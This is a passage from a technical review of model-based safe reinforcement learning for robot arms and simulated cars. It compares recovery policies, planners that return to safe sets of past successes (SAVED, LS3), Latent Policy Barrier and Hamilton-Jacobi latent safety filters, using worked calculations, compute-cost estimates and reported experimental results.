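The critic learns very little from a safe transition far from any obstacle. Its training target is γ times the estimated risk at the next state, which is close to 0, and its output there is soon close to 0 too. The same transition gives the dynamics model a complete example of how the robot moves, with a full image of the result. The model can therefore learn from all 20,000 transitions, and keep learning from every uneventful movement once the robot starts its task. What it learns in open space can help in an emergency, because the arm responds to commands in much the same way near an obstacle until it touches it.

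The recordings have to include the movements that recovery needs. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that can only steer, using a world model trained on recordings in which the car drove straight or turned left but never turned right. Their safety filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the collision. A planner using that model would have trouble planning a right turn for the same reason. The offline data in the image maze have a similar bias, since the experimenters steered the robot towards the nearest wall, while recovery mostly means moving away from one. The robot's own movements during the task supply some of the missing data.

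### Changing the constraint or the goal

A dynamics model predicts how the robot will move but doesn't encode which results are allowed, so the same model can be reused when the constraints change. This could save work in tasks like Thananjeyan and colleagues' second experiment on the surgical arm, where the arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. They collected 10,000 transitions for this experiment, which took about three hours. The zone existed only in software, so it was invisible and did not affect the arm. A model of the arm's movements would therefore have been equally valid wherever the zone was, or without one, but the reactive policy they used would need retraining each time the zone moved.

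A planner still needs a new cost function for each new zone, and in Recovery RL that function is a trained critic. Recorded transitions can be relabelled for the new zone without moving the robot, but the critic must then relearn how likely other states are to lead into it. A classifier like the one Kim and colleagues use is quicker to replace because it only has to recognise forbidden states. With a classifier, however, the planner can't detect danger beyond its horizon.

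Reactive methods can have some of this flexibility if they are trained for it in advance. *AnySafe* trains one latent safety filter on many constraints, each given as an image from the world model's training data. At run time, the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the filter needs no further training.

Planners can also take the task into account. The lowest-risk plan may be to back into a corner and stay there, which gets the robot no closer to its target. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a planner that discards every action sequence whose predicted total cost is above a threshold and picks the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. Li and colleagues built a planner of this type to compare with their reactive recovery policy.

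Suppose three plans have predicted risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and rewards of 1, 5 and 8. With a risk threshold of 0.5, this planner discards the third plan and takes the second, which has the higher reward of the remaining two, whereas a planner that only minimizes risk takes the first. If all three plans exceeded the threshold, this planner would need a fallback, such as taking the plan with the lowest risk. Using reward to choose recovery plans also partly undoes the separation between task and safety that Recovery RL was designed around.

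### The cost of each decision

The planner runs 20,000 model steps, compared with a single pass through the reactive network. How much more computation this takes depends heavily on how the critic scores the predicted states.

The table gives rough counts based on the layer sizes that Thananjeyan and colleagues list. The counts are for a frame of 48 by 64 pixels, a latent state of 32 numbers, actions with two components and a single critic. The critic on latent states has two hidden layers of 256 units, the size the team used for tasks without images.

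| Method | Multiplications per recovery action | Compared with the reactive network |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive network | about 17.5 million | 1 |
| Planner, critic on latent states | about 2.5 billion | about 140 times |
| Planner, critic on decoded frames | at least 350 billion | at least 20,000 times |

The last row leaves out the decoder, which would add a similar amount again. Rating one frame with the critic takes about as much computation as a whole decision by the reactive network, and the planner has to rate 20,000 predicted frames.

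A graphics processor can evaluate all 400 sequences of a round at once, but it has to compute the ten steps of each sequence in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. The five rounds also have to run one after another, so each decision takes at least 50 consecutive model steps on any processor. Halving the horizon would halve this number, but the planner would then predict only as far as the expected collision in the image maze. *Pixels to Proofs* replaces random sampling with a search that follows the model's gradient, which may need far fewer sequences, but the steps of each sequence still have to run in order.

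## The case for planning back to states of past success

A planner that only minimizes risk gives the robot no destination, so the robot may back into a corner and stay there. A better destination is a state from which the robot has completed the task before, because it can stay out of danger by finishing the task the same way. Several methods therefore require each plan to end in the safe set, which contains these states, though the states along the way may be new. These methods do not need to switch between a task policy and a recovery policy, because every plan already includes a path back to the safe set.

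Suppose a robot has a perfect model, plans three movements ahead, and always gets the same result from the same movement in the same state. Its current plan passes through two new states, A and B, and ends in C, which belongs to the safe set, the states from earlier successful runs. After the first movement, the robot is at A, and the rest of the plan still leads to C in two movements. The recording of the earlier run supplies a third, which leads to the next state of that run. The robot therefore has a valid three-step plan again, and the same argument holds at every later step. The robot can look for a shorter route at each step, but it only takes one that also ends in the safe set. When it finishes the task by a new route, the states of that route join the set, so the robot can try more new states on the next run.

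### Storing the states of successful runs

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) has robots plan back to states of past success while learning their own dynamics. It builds on work by control theorists Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli, whose guarantees apply to systems with known dynamics.

SAVED takes as input states with fewer than 17 numbers, such as positions and velocities, rather than images. The robot always starts from roughly the same place and has a fixed goal. It receives a penalty of 1 for every step outside the goal, so the quickest run has the lowest total penalty. People or simple controllers first supply demonstrations, which may be slow but must reach the goal without violating constraints. The states in these demonstrations form the first safe set.

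At each time step, the planner looks for the H actions that minimize

E[C₀ + C₁ + … + C_(H−1) + V(x_H)]

where C is the cost of each step and V is a learned estimate of the cost still to come after the last predicted state, x_H. Without V, the planner would see no difference between two plans that both end short of the goal. Two conditions restrict the search:

1. The density ρ(x_H) must be greater than 0.
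2. The probability that all predicted states satisfy the constraints must be at least β.

The density model uses a top-hat kernel, which puts the same positive density everywhere within a distance α of a stored state and zero density everywhere else. A plan therefore meets the first condition if it ends within α of a state from a successful run. In the simulated navigation tasks, α was 3 units.

The second condition is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out. An ensemble of five dynamics networks simulates each action sequence several times, with varying results, and the planner discards the sequence if too many simulations violate a constraint. With β = 0.8 and 20 simulations, for example, it would discard a sequence if more than 4 simulations violated a constraint. It also discards a sequence if even one simulation ends outside the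 safe set.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested SAVED on surgical knot tying with the da Vinci arms. One arm wraps a thread around the other, and SAVED controlled that wrapping movement while hand-written code did the rest. SAVED started from 100 demonstrations averaging about 34 steps, and the arm had to stay within 1 cm of them. SAVED succeeded in over 75% of the first 50 training runs, which took about an hour, while the two comparison methods succeeded in less than 5%. One of these, a model-free learner that started from the same demonstrations, violated the constraint almost every time. The other, a planner without the safe set and the value function, rarely violated the constraint but almost never tied the knot. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 trials, in about 22 steps on average.

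The knot experiment doesn't separate the effect of the safe set from that of the value function, but in simulated navigation tasks the team also ran SAVED with only the safe set removed. That version succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles, while the full method never violated a constraint. On a simple simulated reaching task, the safe set made no difference.

The kernel width α needed tuning. When it was too small, the robot could barely explore, and when it was too large, the robot wandered into unsafe regions early in training. The safe set also doesn't record the order of states. When the arm had to trace a figure of eight, SAVED found a shortcut at the crossing, so the team had to split the figure in two and train on each part separately.

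### Why distances between images mislead

The top-hat model relies on nearby states being easy to reach from each other. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan (2022) identifies this requirement as the obstacle to using SAVED with images, because images have no natural distance with this property.

Suppose the robot appears as a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background, in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. If the square moves 5 pixels, 16 pixels turn black and 16 turn white. Each pixel has three colour values, so the distance between the two images is √96 ≈ 9.8. If the square moves 40 pixels, across most of the workspace, the distance is also 9.8. If the robot stays still and the lighting raises every value by 0.1, the distance is √(12,288 · 0.01) ≈ 11.1. No choice of α accepts the small movement and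 rejects the large one, and the change in lighting produces a larger distance than either movement.

Searching the list of stored states also comes to require a lot of computation. One later image task used 500 successful demonstrations of up to 150 steps each, or up to 75,000 stored frames. A planner that checks 100,000 predicted end states for each action would need up to 7.5 billion comparisons per action if it compared every end state with every frame.

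### Learning the safe set as a classifier

In *LS3*, Wilcox and colleagues replaced the stored list with a network that estimates whether a latent state belongs to the safe set. The time per estimate doesn't grow with the number of recorded runs.

They first train the encoder, cropping the images at random, which they found made the latent states more useful for planning. Changing the length of the latent state from 32 numbers made little difference. The other networks then learn from the latent states:

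| Network | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | A range of next latent states for a given action |
| Safe-set classifier | Whether the robot can complete the task from this state |
| Constraint classifier | The probability that this state violates a constraint |
| Goal classifier | Whether the task is complete |
| Value function | How long the robot will still need to reach the goal |

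Wilcox and colleagues update these networks with the new data after every ten runs in simulation or five on the real robot. Unlike the Recovery RL planner, the published algorithm doesn't update the encoder, so the latent state may never properly represent an object that was missing from the offline images.

The obvious way to train the safe-set classifier is to label states from successful runs 1 and all others 0. This fails where successful and failed runs overlap. Every run starts in the same place, for example, so the early states of a failed run look like those of a successful one but carry the label 0. Wilcox and colleagues therefore use a target that also depends on the next state:

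target = max(indicator, γ_S · f(next state))

The indicator is 1 if the state belongs to a successful run and 0 otherwise, f is the classifier's output, and γ_S is a discount between 0 and 1. A state from a failed run now gets a high target if the classifier rates the next state highly.

Suppose a share p of the recorded runs through some long stretch of states succeeded, and the classifier can't tell the successful runs from the failed ones there. With simple labels its output would settle at p. With the new target it settles where f = p + (1 − p) · γ_S · f, which gives

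f = p / (1 − γ_S · (1 − p))

For p = 0.5 and γ_S = 0.9, the value used in the block-pushing task, f is 0.91 instead of 0.5. The stretch now counts as safe, because the threshold is 0.8. But f is no longer a success rate. By this calculation, a stretch from which only 29% of runs succeeded would also reach 0.8. The classifier's output shows that the robot has succeeded from similar states, but gives much less information about how often.

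### One decision in LS3

The planner searches with CEM for the H actions that maximize

E[f_G(z₁) + … + f_G(z_(H−1)) + V(z_H)]

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the predicted latent states, f_G is the goal classifier and V is the value function. Like SAVED, it has two conditions. The last state must lie in the safe set with sufficient probability, and every state before it must have a probability of violating a constraint of at most 0.2. Unlike SAVED, LS3 doesn't discard plans that break a condition. It gives them a large negative score, so they lose to any plan that meets both conditions.

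In the block-pushing task, the planner draws 1,000 action sequences, simulates each 20 times, repeats the search for 5 rounds and looks 3 steps ahead:

1,000 · 20 · 5 · 3 = 300,000 predicted steps per action

The Recovery RL planner needs 20,000 model steps per action. With H = 5, the navigation task takes 500,000, and the real robot, which uses 2,000 sequences, takes a million. The dynamics networks are small, at about 29,000 multiplications per step, but the classifiers that rate the results are larger. In the pushing task, the total is roughly 100 billion multiplications per action, thousands of times as many as the reactive recovery network needs. The short horizon reduces waiting time because only 15 model steps have to run one after another, compared with 50 for the Recovery RL planner.

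One remedy is to train a reactive network to copy the planner. Thananjeyan did this while the planner, which had no safe set, was still improving. Evaluating the policy became up to 80 times faster in simulation. On a surgical robot, each decision became up to 20 times faster, but the time to evaluate the policy fell by only 53% because of hardware limits. A copy of LS3 made this way would not check at run time whether its actions still lead back to the safe set.

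### When no plan reaches the safe set

A valid plan always exists when the model is perfect, but a search with a learned model may not find one. In each round of the search, LS3 checks whether at least one plan ends in the safe set. If none does, it multiplies the classifier's threshold by 0.8 and restarts the search. The threshold starts at 0.8 in most tasks, then falls to 0.64, 0.512 and so on until some plan qualifies.

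This rule keeps the robot moving, but it can weaken the safety condition unnoticed. That is an inference from the rule, since Wilcox and colleagues don't report how often the threshold fell. A classifier of this type always outputs more than 0, so any plan will pass after enough cuts. After ten cuts the threshold is 0.086. By the calculation above for the pushing task, a stretch of states needs a success rate of 29% to pass at a threshold of 0.8, 15% at 0.64 and under 10% at 0.512.

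A cut in the threshold can have two causes. The robot may have strayed more than H steps from the safe set, in which case accepting a less familiar end state is reasonable. Or the model may be wrong, for example because a change in lighting has produced a latent state unlike any in the training data. The plan that finally qualifies may then do so because of the model's error. The threshold falls in the same way in both cases, and the robot doesn't signal that it is relying on a weaker condition. It could easily count the cuts and stop or call for help after the second or third.

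The constraint classifier's limit stays at 0.2, so the planner still penalizes plans that appear to hit an obstacle. But if every candidate plan exceeds that limit, the search returns one of them anyway.

### Results on four tasks

In the 2021 experiments by Wilcox and colleagues, the navigation task is to move a point around a large obstacle. In the reaching task, a simulated two-jointed arm has to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the pushing task, a simulated robot has to push three blocks forward one after another without any falling off the table. The researchers supplied 50 successful demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 500 for the third, along with recordings that contained violations.

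The LS3 paper compares LS3 with SACfD, a model-free learner that starts by imitating the demonstrations and is penalized for violations. It also tests SACfD with a Recovery RL recovery policy, and LS3 without its safe set. Each table cell gives the share of training episodes that ended in success, followed by the share with a violation, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | LS3 | LS3 without safe set | SACfD | SACfD with recovery policy |
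|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% / 0.5% | 81.8% / 1.9% | 36.3% / 0.6% | 18.4% / 0.1% |
| Reaching | 87.0% / 10.2% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 50.2% / 14.6% | 47.3% / 14.2% |
| Pushing | 64.8% / 10.7% | 36.6% / 12.2% | 42.5% / 3.3% | 46.6% / 5.4% |

LS3 completed every task more often than the other methods. The safe set accounts for much of this advantage, since removing it lowered LS3's success rate by 13 to 28 percentage points. The safe set also reduced violations, by more than half in navigation and reaching but only slightly in pushing.

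In pushing, however, LS3 violated constraints about twice as often as the model-free learner with a recovery policy. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the model-free methods violated constraints less because they rarely reached the dangerous part of the task. Dividing successes by violations roughly adjusts for this. In pushing, LS3 had about 6 successes per violation, the learner with a recovery policy about 9, and SACfD alone about 13, so the explanation may account for some of the gap but doesn't account for all of it. In reaching, LS3 did better, with 8.5 successes per violation compared with a little over 3 for each of the model-free methods.

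The figures cover all of training, including the early episodes, so they favor methods that learn quickly. *Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3)*, the project's web page, reports that both SACfD versions eventually matched LS3. LS3's advantage is that it reaches that performance sooner and fails less on the way.

In the fourth task, a real da Vinci arm had to pull a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle, so the planner had to predict how the rest of the cable would bend. LS3 soon finished the task faster than the demonstrations. The model-free methods failed to learn it and violated constraints more often. This result comes from three runs per method and 420 successful demonstrations. All methods received a mask marking the cable's pixels, so they didn't have to find the cable in the frame.

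In another test, LS3 was trained without the next-state term in the classifier's target. It did about as well in navigation, learned more slowly in reaching and did much worse in pushing. This fits the calculation above, because γ_S was only 0.3 in navigation and reaching, which makes the term's effect much smaller. In reaching the threshold was 0.5, so a stretch where half the runs succeeded would score 0.59 with the term, comfortably above the threshold, but exactly 0.5 without it.

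Wilcox and colleagues also tried planning horizons of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 steps in the pushing task. Three steps worked best. With one step, the robot learned quickly but then hardly improved, because it could never move far from what it had already done. When the horizon was too long, it couldn't complete the task reliably, which they attributed to errors in the model. A longer horizon also lets the robot stray further before it has to return, so the test doesn't show which of the two caused the failures. SAVED, which had access to its positions, had used horizons of 10 to 25 steps.

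Raising the safe-set threshold generally improved performance in the pushing task, and after offline training alone the robot could complete the task only if the threshold was high enough. At very high thresholds, though, the planner chose states that the classifier rated too highly, a form of model exploitation. The automatic threshold cuts are more of a concern because lower thresholds generally gave worse results when the team set them by hand.

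### The recovery policy in the comparison

The table seems to show that planning back to past success beats a recovery policy at completing tasks, but the strength of that evidence depends on which kind of recovery policy was tested. Wilcox and colleagues used the published Recovery RL code but don't state whether they ran its reactive policy or its planner. It was probably the reactive policy, because the only additional settings they list for it are a discount and a risk threshold, with no planning horizon.

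These settings also determine when the recovery policy takes over. For an accurate critic, the same calculation as for the surgical arm gives the following:

| Task | γ | Risk threshold | Recovery starts before a certain collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 steps |
| Pushing | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 step |
| Reaching | 0.55 | 0.7 | Not at all |
| Cable routing | 0.55 | 0.7 | Not at all |

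In reaching and cable routing, the estimate one step before the collision is 0.55, still below the threshold. If the code counts a violation one step earlier than this calculation, each lead time grows by one step. A critic that overestimates risk would also trigger recovery sooner. Even so, the recovery policy had far less time to act in these tasks than on the surgical arm, where it took control five steps ahead.

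The results are consistent with this calculation. Adding recovery clearly reduced violations only in navigation, where it had several steps in which to act. Violations there fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, but the success rate halved. Recovery changed almost nothing in reaching, and violations rose in pushing. Wilcox and colleagues tried three or four settings for each simulated task and kept the one that performed best, which may have favoured settings that rarely interrupted the task policy. Their experiments are good evidence that the safe set helps a planner, but weak evidence that LS3 would beat a recovery policy that starts in time.

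### What the safe set requires

A safe set can't start empty, so someone has to demonstrate at least a few successes. SAVED completed a navigation task consistently with 20 demonstrations and sometimes with 10. LS3 used between 50 and 500. Recovery RL needs recordings of crashes but no successful runs, which is useful in tasks where nobody can demonstrate a solution.

The safe set also depends on the task staying the same. If the goal moves, the old successes lead to the wrong place. If a new obstacle blocks the route, a state can remain in the safe set even though the only known way to the goal now ends in a collision. LS3 would have to rely on its constraint classifier to detect the obstacle, and its planning horizon of 3 to 5 steps gives it little warning.

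Thananjeyan describes a safe set of past successes as conservative, and says Recovery RL implies a much larger one, containing everything the critic rates as low-risk. On an empty table, the critic would let the robot go almost anywhere, while a safe set built from 50 similar demonstrations covers a narrow corridor. The corridor makes learning faster if it leads to a good solution, but the robot may never find a much better route that lies more than a few steps outside it.

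### Steering an imitation policy back to familiar states

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) keeps the idea of returning to past successes but drops both the search over random action sequences and the learned classifier. It starts with a policy that has learned to imitate expert demonstrations from camera images. Such policies typically fail when a small mistake brings the robot to a state that no demonstration contains. The policy responds badly to that state, and the mistakes build up.

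The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that refines random numbers into a sequence of movements over up to 100 small steps. Sun and Song train it on the demonstrations alone. They then train a latent dynamics model on the demonstrations and recordings of the policy's attempts, good and bad, including attempts by half-trained versions. The dynamics model uses the policy's encoder, which stays fixed.

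While the robot works, the method repeats the following steps:

1. The encoder turns the camera image into a latent state z.
2. The method finds the closest latent state in the demonstrations, z_NN, and computes the score δ(z) = ‖z − z_NN‖².
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the policy chooses the movements as usual.
4. If it is above, the dynamics model predicts where the policy's half-refined movements would lead. The last 10 refinement steps then shift the movements in the direction that brings the predicted state closer to a demonstrated one.

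This applies SAVED's nearest-neighbour test to latent states. It works on images because of how the encoder was trained. Sun and Song tested three encoders on two simulated tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and moving a hammer with two arms. The method succeeded in 65% and 85% of attempts with the policy's own encoder, which had learned only what it needed to imitate the expert. It succeeded in 61% and 79% with a general-purpose vision network, but only 47% and 68% with an encoder trained to reconstruct images, no better than the policy alone (56% and 68%). LS3 also trains its encoder to reconstruct images, but the result doesn't carry over directly because LS3 then learns a classifier on top, which can ignore irrelevant differences between images, unlike a plain distance. The result still suggests that LS3 might gain from a different encoder.

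The next table gives success rates on five sets of simulated tasks. The middle column gives the rates after the team retrained the policy on the demonstrations and its own successful attempts.

| Task | Imitation policy alone | Retrained with its successes | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on peg | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Two-arm transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Hanging a tool | 27% | 29% | 39% |
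| Pushing a T-shaped block | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Ten household-style tasks | 65% | 71% | 75% |

Adding all the attempts, including the failures, to the policy's training data made the policy worse on every task. The same attempts improved the dynamics model, which only has to learn what each movement does. Success at hanging the tool rose with the number of attempts, up to about 300.

On a real robot that had to fit a belt around two pulleys, the correction raised success from 55% to 75%, with 40 trials for each condition. In another test, a robot had to put a cup on a saucer but began with its camera pointing at neither. The imitation policy moved the robot further in the wrong direction until a joint reached its limit. With the correction, the robot tilted the camera down, found the cup and finished the task.

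Sun and Song also replaced the correction with a planner that samples action sequences and picks the one predicted to end closest to the demonstrations, which is nearer to what SAVED and LS3 do. The planner succeeded in 32% of attempts at hanging the tool and 80% at the two-arm transport, better than the policy alone but below the original method's 39% and 85%. Optimizing the movements directly by gradient descent did worst, at 26% and 73%. Sun and Song suggest that free optimization leads to movements that neither the policy nor the dynamics model was trained on. The original method avoids much of this because the policy keeps pulling the movements back towards those an expert would make.

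Sun and Song acknowledge that the method corrects only small, short deviations. The threshold test uses the robot's current state, so the correction starts after the robot has drifted, whereas a safety critic can reject a movement before the robot makes it. A low threshold can also leave the robot stuck, for example while it is inserting the hook in the tool-hanging task.

The most important limitation for safety is that the score measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. A harmless view from an unusual angle gets a high score, and a state a few millimetres from an obstacle gets a low one if the expert passed equally close. The experiments count successes and don't report constraint violations, so they show that steering back towards past success makes a robot more reliable, but not how many collisions it prevents.

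## The case for training a reactive policy inside the model

A latent safety filter estimates danger directly, unlike Latent Policy Barrier. Nakamura and colleagues train the filter's recovery policy inside the latent dynamics model before the policy controls the robot, so the robot doesn't have to search for a plan during an emergency.

### Finding the point of no return

The method builds on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. It starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in forbidden states and positive elsewhere. For a cart approaching a wall, the margin could be the distance to the wall. A positive margin doesn't make the cart safe, because it may be moving too fast to stop in time.

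The value function V(s) accounts for this. It gives the lowest margin the system will ever reach from state s if it takes the best possible actions from now on:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The maximum picks the best action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way.

Suppose the cart moves 2 m per step, and braking cuts its speed by 1 m per step before each move. If it starts 3 m from the wall and brakes, it moves 1 m and then stops. Its margins are 3, 2 and 2, so V = 2. If it starts 0.5 m from the wall, even the hardest braking takes its margin to −0.5, so V = −0.5. The cart hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. The unsafe set is all states with a negative value.

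The traditional way to solve this equation is to compute V on a grid of states. That works for a car described by two coordinates and a heading, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten points per variable, a latent state of 544 numbers would need 10⁵⁴⁴ cells.

### The latent version

Nobody can easily write down the distance to a spill, so Nakamura and colleagues learn the margin from images that people have labelled as showing a failure or not. A small classifier reads the latent state z, and training minimizes

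loss = average over safe states of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failures of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

This pushes the output above δ for safe states and below −δ for failures. The labels only have to mark failures that are already visible. The value function then identifies the earlier states that lead to them, using the dynamics model's prediction z′ of the next latent state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

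E averages over the randomness in the prediction. To make sure that repeated updates converge on a single solution, the team trains on a discounted form:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Suppose the margin is 1 in every state before an unavoidable failure and −1 at the failure. Then the value k steps before the failure is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9999, which the team used, the value 100 steps before the failure is still −0.98. With γ = 0.85, the value five steps before the failure is +0.11, so the equation wrongly classifies that state as safe.

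Each training rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any real scene. The model then predicts the following states from the recovery policy's actions. For continuous actions, DDPG trains the value function and the policy. Recovery RL uses the same algorithm for its reactive policy, but here the policy maximizes the safety value instead of minimizing the estimated risk.

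At run time, the model predicts the latent state z′ that would follow the task policy's proposed action. The switching rule is

- if V(z′) > ε, execute the task policy's action
- otherwise, execute the recovery policy's action.

In theory ε can be 0, but the team used 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays. The robot therefore still uses the model, but only to predict one step per decision.

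### A worst margin instead of a probability

The safety critic in Recovery RL estimates the discounted probability of a violation under the policies that currently drive the robot. The value function V gives the worst margin along the best path the robot could take. When the arm is 2 cm from an obstacle and the task policy is likely to push into it, a critic trained on that task policy alone rates the state as dangerous, but V is positive if the arm can still back away. V doesn't depend on the task policy, so one filter can protect several task policies. This assumes that the recovery policy will find the way out.

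The difference also affects how far ahead each method can detect danger. In Recovery RL, a high γ makes the critic flag too many states, perhaps because the critic also counts failures that a better policy would avoid. V counts only unavoidable failures, so it can use a γ very close to 1.

V is less suitable for judging rare failures, because it isn't a probability. Suppose the best action from some state leads to a value of 0.9 with 90% probability and −0.9 with 10% probability. The average is 0.72, well above the threshold of 0.4, so the filter lets the robot enter that state. If the failure came one step later, a safety critic with γ = 0.6 would give a risk of 0.06, which exceeds the planner's threshold of 0.05 in the image maze. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several sampled predictions could replace the average.

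### The simulated car

Their first test was simple enough to have a known answer. A simulated car moving at 1 m/s must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, and it can only turn left, turn right or go straight. The latent filter receives an image and the car's heading. The team trained its world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving, each up to 100 steps long. The model compresses each observation to 544 numbers. They cut the imagined rollouts at 25 steps to limit prediction drift. At 0.05 seconds per step, the car travels 1.25 m in 25 steps, which is more than the obstacle's 1 m width.

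The latent filter was compared with a privileged filter, which had access to the car's exact position and dynamics, and both were checked against a grid solution. The table shows how the two value functions classified the states.

| | Safe, classified as safe | Unsafe, classified as safe | Safe, classified as unsafe | Unsafe, classified as unsafe | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent filter | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 0.984 |
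| Privileged filter | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% | 0.987 |

The F1 score of 0.984 that the paper highlights comes from this table. It measures how well the sign of the value function matches the grid solution, not how often the car avoids a crash. It is calculated for the safe states, which are the majority:

F1 = 2 · 75.9 / (2 · 75.9 + 0.3 + 2.1) = 0.984

The same calculation for the unsafe states gives about 0.95. The latent filter's errors were mostly on the cautious side, since it classified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the privileged filter.

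The team tested the recovery policies by starting the car from 250 states in which the exact solution guarantees that it can stay safe. The latent policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of them and the privileged policy from 246. Using images therefore reduced safety only slightly in this task, where random driving covers almost everything that can happen.

### Lifting a block out of clutter

The second test was to lift a green block from between two red ones in simulation. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so avoiding contact is not enough. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

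The task policy came from Dreamer, a method that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. The policy's reward already included a penalty for toppling a block. The team compared the latent filter with a safety critic like Srinivasan's, which they trained in the same world model with the same failure classifier. They tested each method from 50 random starting positions.

| Method | Lifted without toppling | Toppled a block | Didn't finish |
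|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Because the world model and classifier were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the value function. The latent filter had the best success rate, but the evidence that it is safer is weak. It toppled blocks in 10 runs, compared with 14 and 11 for the critic at its two thresholds, and chance could easily account for the difference. The stronger result is that the filter reduced violations without leaving any run unfinished, which the critic did not do at either threshold. The experiment included no planner, so it doesn't show whether a trained policy recovers better than planning with the same model.

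### An open bag of sweets

The hardware test used a Franka arm, two cameras and an open bag of Skittles, and any spilled sweet counted as a failure. The world model used DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of general images, and learned only to predict how DINOv2's output would change. The team collected 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 contained random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag safely and 150 showed it spilling sweets. Labelling the frame in each recording where a spill began took about two and a half hours.

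When a person controlling the arm tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement. When the person moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the arm, and it didn't intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end.

The team then applied the same filter to two policies that had learned from human demonstrations. They deliberately made one unsafe by demonstrating lifts from the closed end of the bag with the opening sealed, so that nothing could fall out. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The reported 63.6% fall in failures is the relative drop from 11 to 4, on a policy built to fail, and the spill rate fell by about 47 percentage points. Three of the four remaining failures involved a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The other policy had learned from safe lifts and spilled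 one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

The filter also worked on differently coloured Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the dynamics model could not predict how they would move.

### Stopping the spill without stopping the task

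*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports a problem with the switching rule. The team ran a policy with both safe and unsafe behaviors 60 times on the same kind of bag. Without a filter, it spilled in 62% of runs and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of runs instead, so the success rate stayed at 38%.

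Their alternative looks for an action close to the proposed one that doesn't lower the safety value too quickly. It accepts an action a if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z, recovery action) − ε)

where Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking action a, and α is below 1. Suppose the recovery action has a value of 0.60, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85. Any action with a value of at least 0.52 is then acceptable, and the robot executes the one nearest to the task policy's proposal. With this rule the robot again spilled nothing, and it succeeded in 80% of runs.

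The rule needs accurate values for ordinary task movements, but the recovery policy chooses the actions during the imagined rollouts, so the value function mostly learns about cautious movements. The team therefore drew half the rollouts from the task policy. Without this mixture, a filter protecting a fixed unsafe lift made erratic movements and let the bag spill in 20% of trials. They also had to penalize steep changes in the margin function, because a plain classifier gives nearly the same value to all actions until failure is close.

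### Choosing the constraint at run time

*AnySafe* lets the user set the constraint with an image. Its value function and recovery policy take as input a second latent state, z_c, which encodes that image. In every training rollout, z_c encodes an image chosen at random from the recordings.

The margin is now the negative similarity between the current state and the constraint. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. A state counts as a failure when its margin is below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.7, a state with a similarity of 0.9 has a margin of −0.9 and counts as a failure, while a state with a similarity of 0.5 does not. The team sets δ by conformal prediction, using pairs of images that people have labelled as similar or not.

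They can change δ without retraining. Subtracting δ from every margin lowers every path's worst margin by δ, so the best path doesn't change and the new value is V − δ.

The plain latent state was a poor basis for judging similarity, so the team added a small network, the failure projector, and trained it to match similarity scores computed from known positions. In a simulated car task with 50 different constraint images, the full method classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 48% without the projector. Its recovery policy stayed safe from 92.4% of starting states. A latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle stayed safe from 90.8%, though the team tested it only on that obstacle.

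*AnySafe* tested its filter on a Franka arm that had to sweep small objects across a table without letting them enter a region shown in an image. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 300 with a person controlling the arm and 1,000 with random movements. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden regions, then replayed them with the filter active. Fewer than 2% of the resulting states were inside the forbidden region. Three filters that were each trained for one region did worse, because many of the forbidden regions matched none of theirs. When the team chose a region between two of the trained ones, none of the three filters detected it, but *AnySafe* did.

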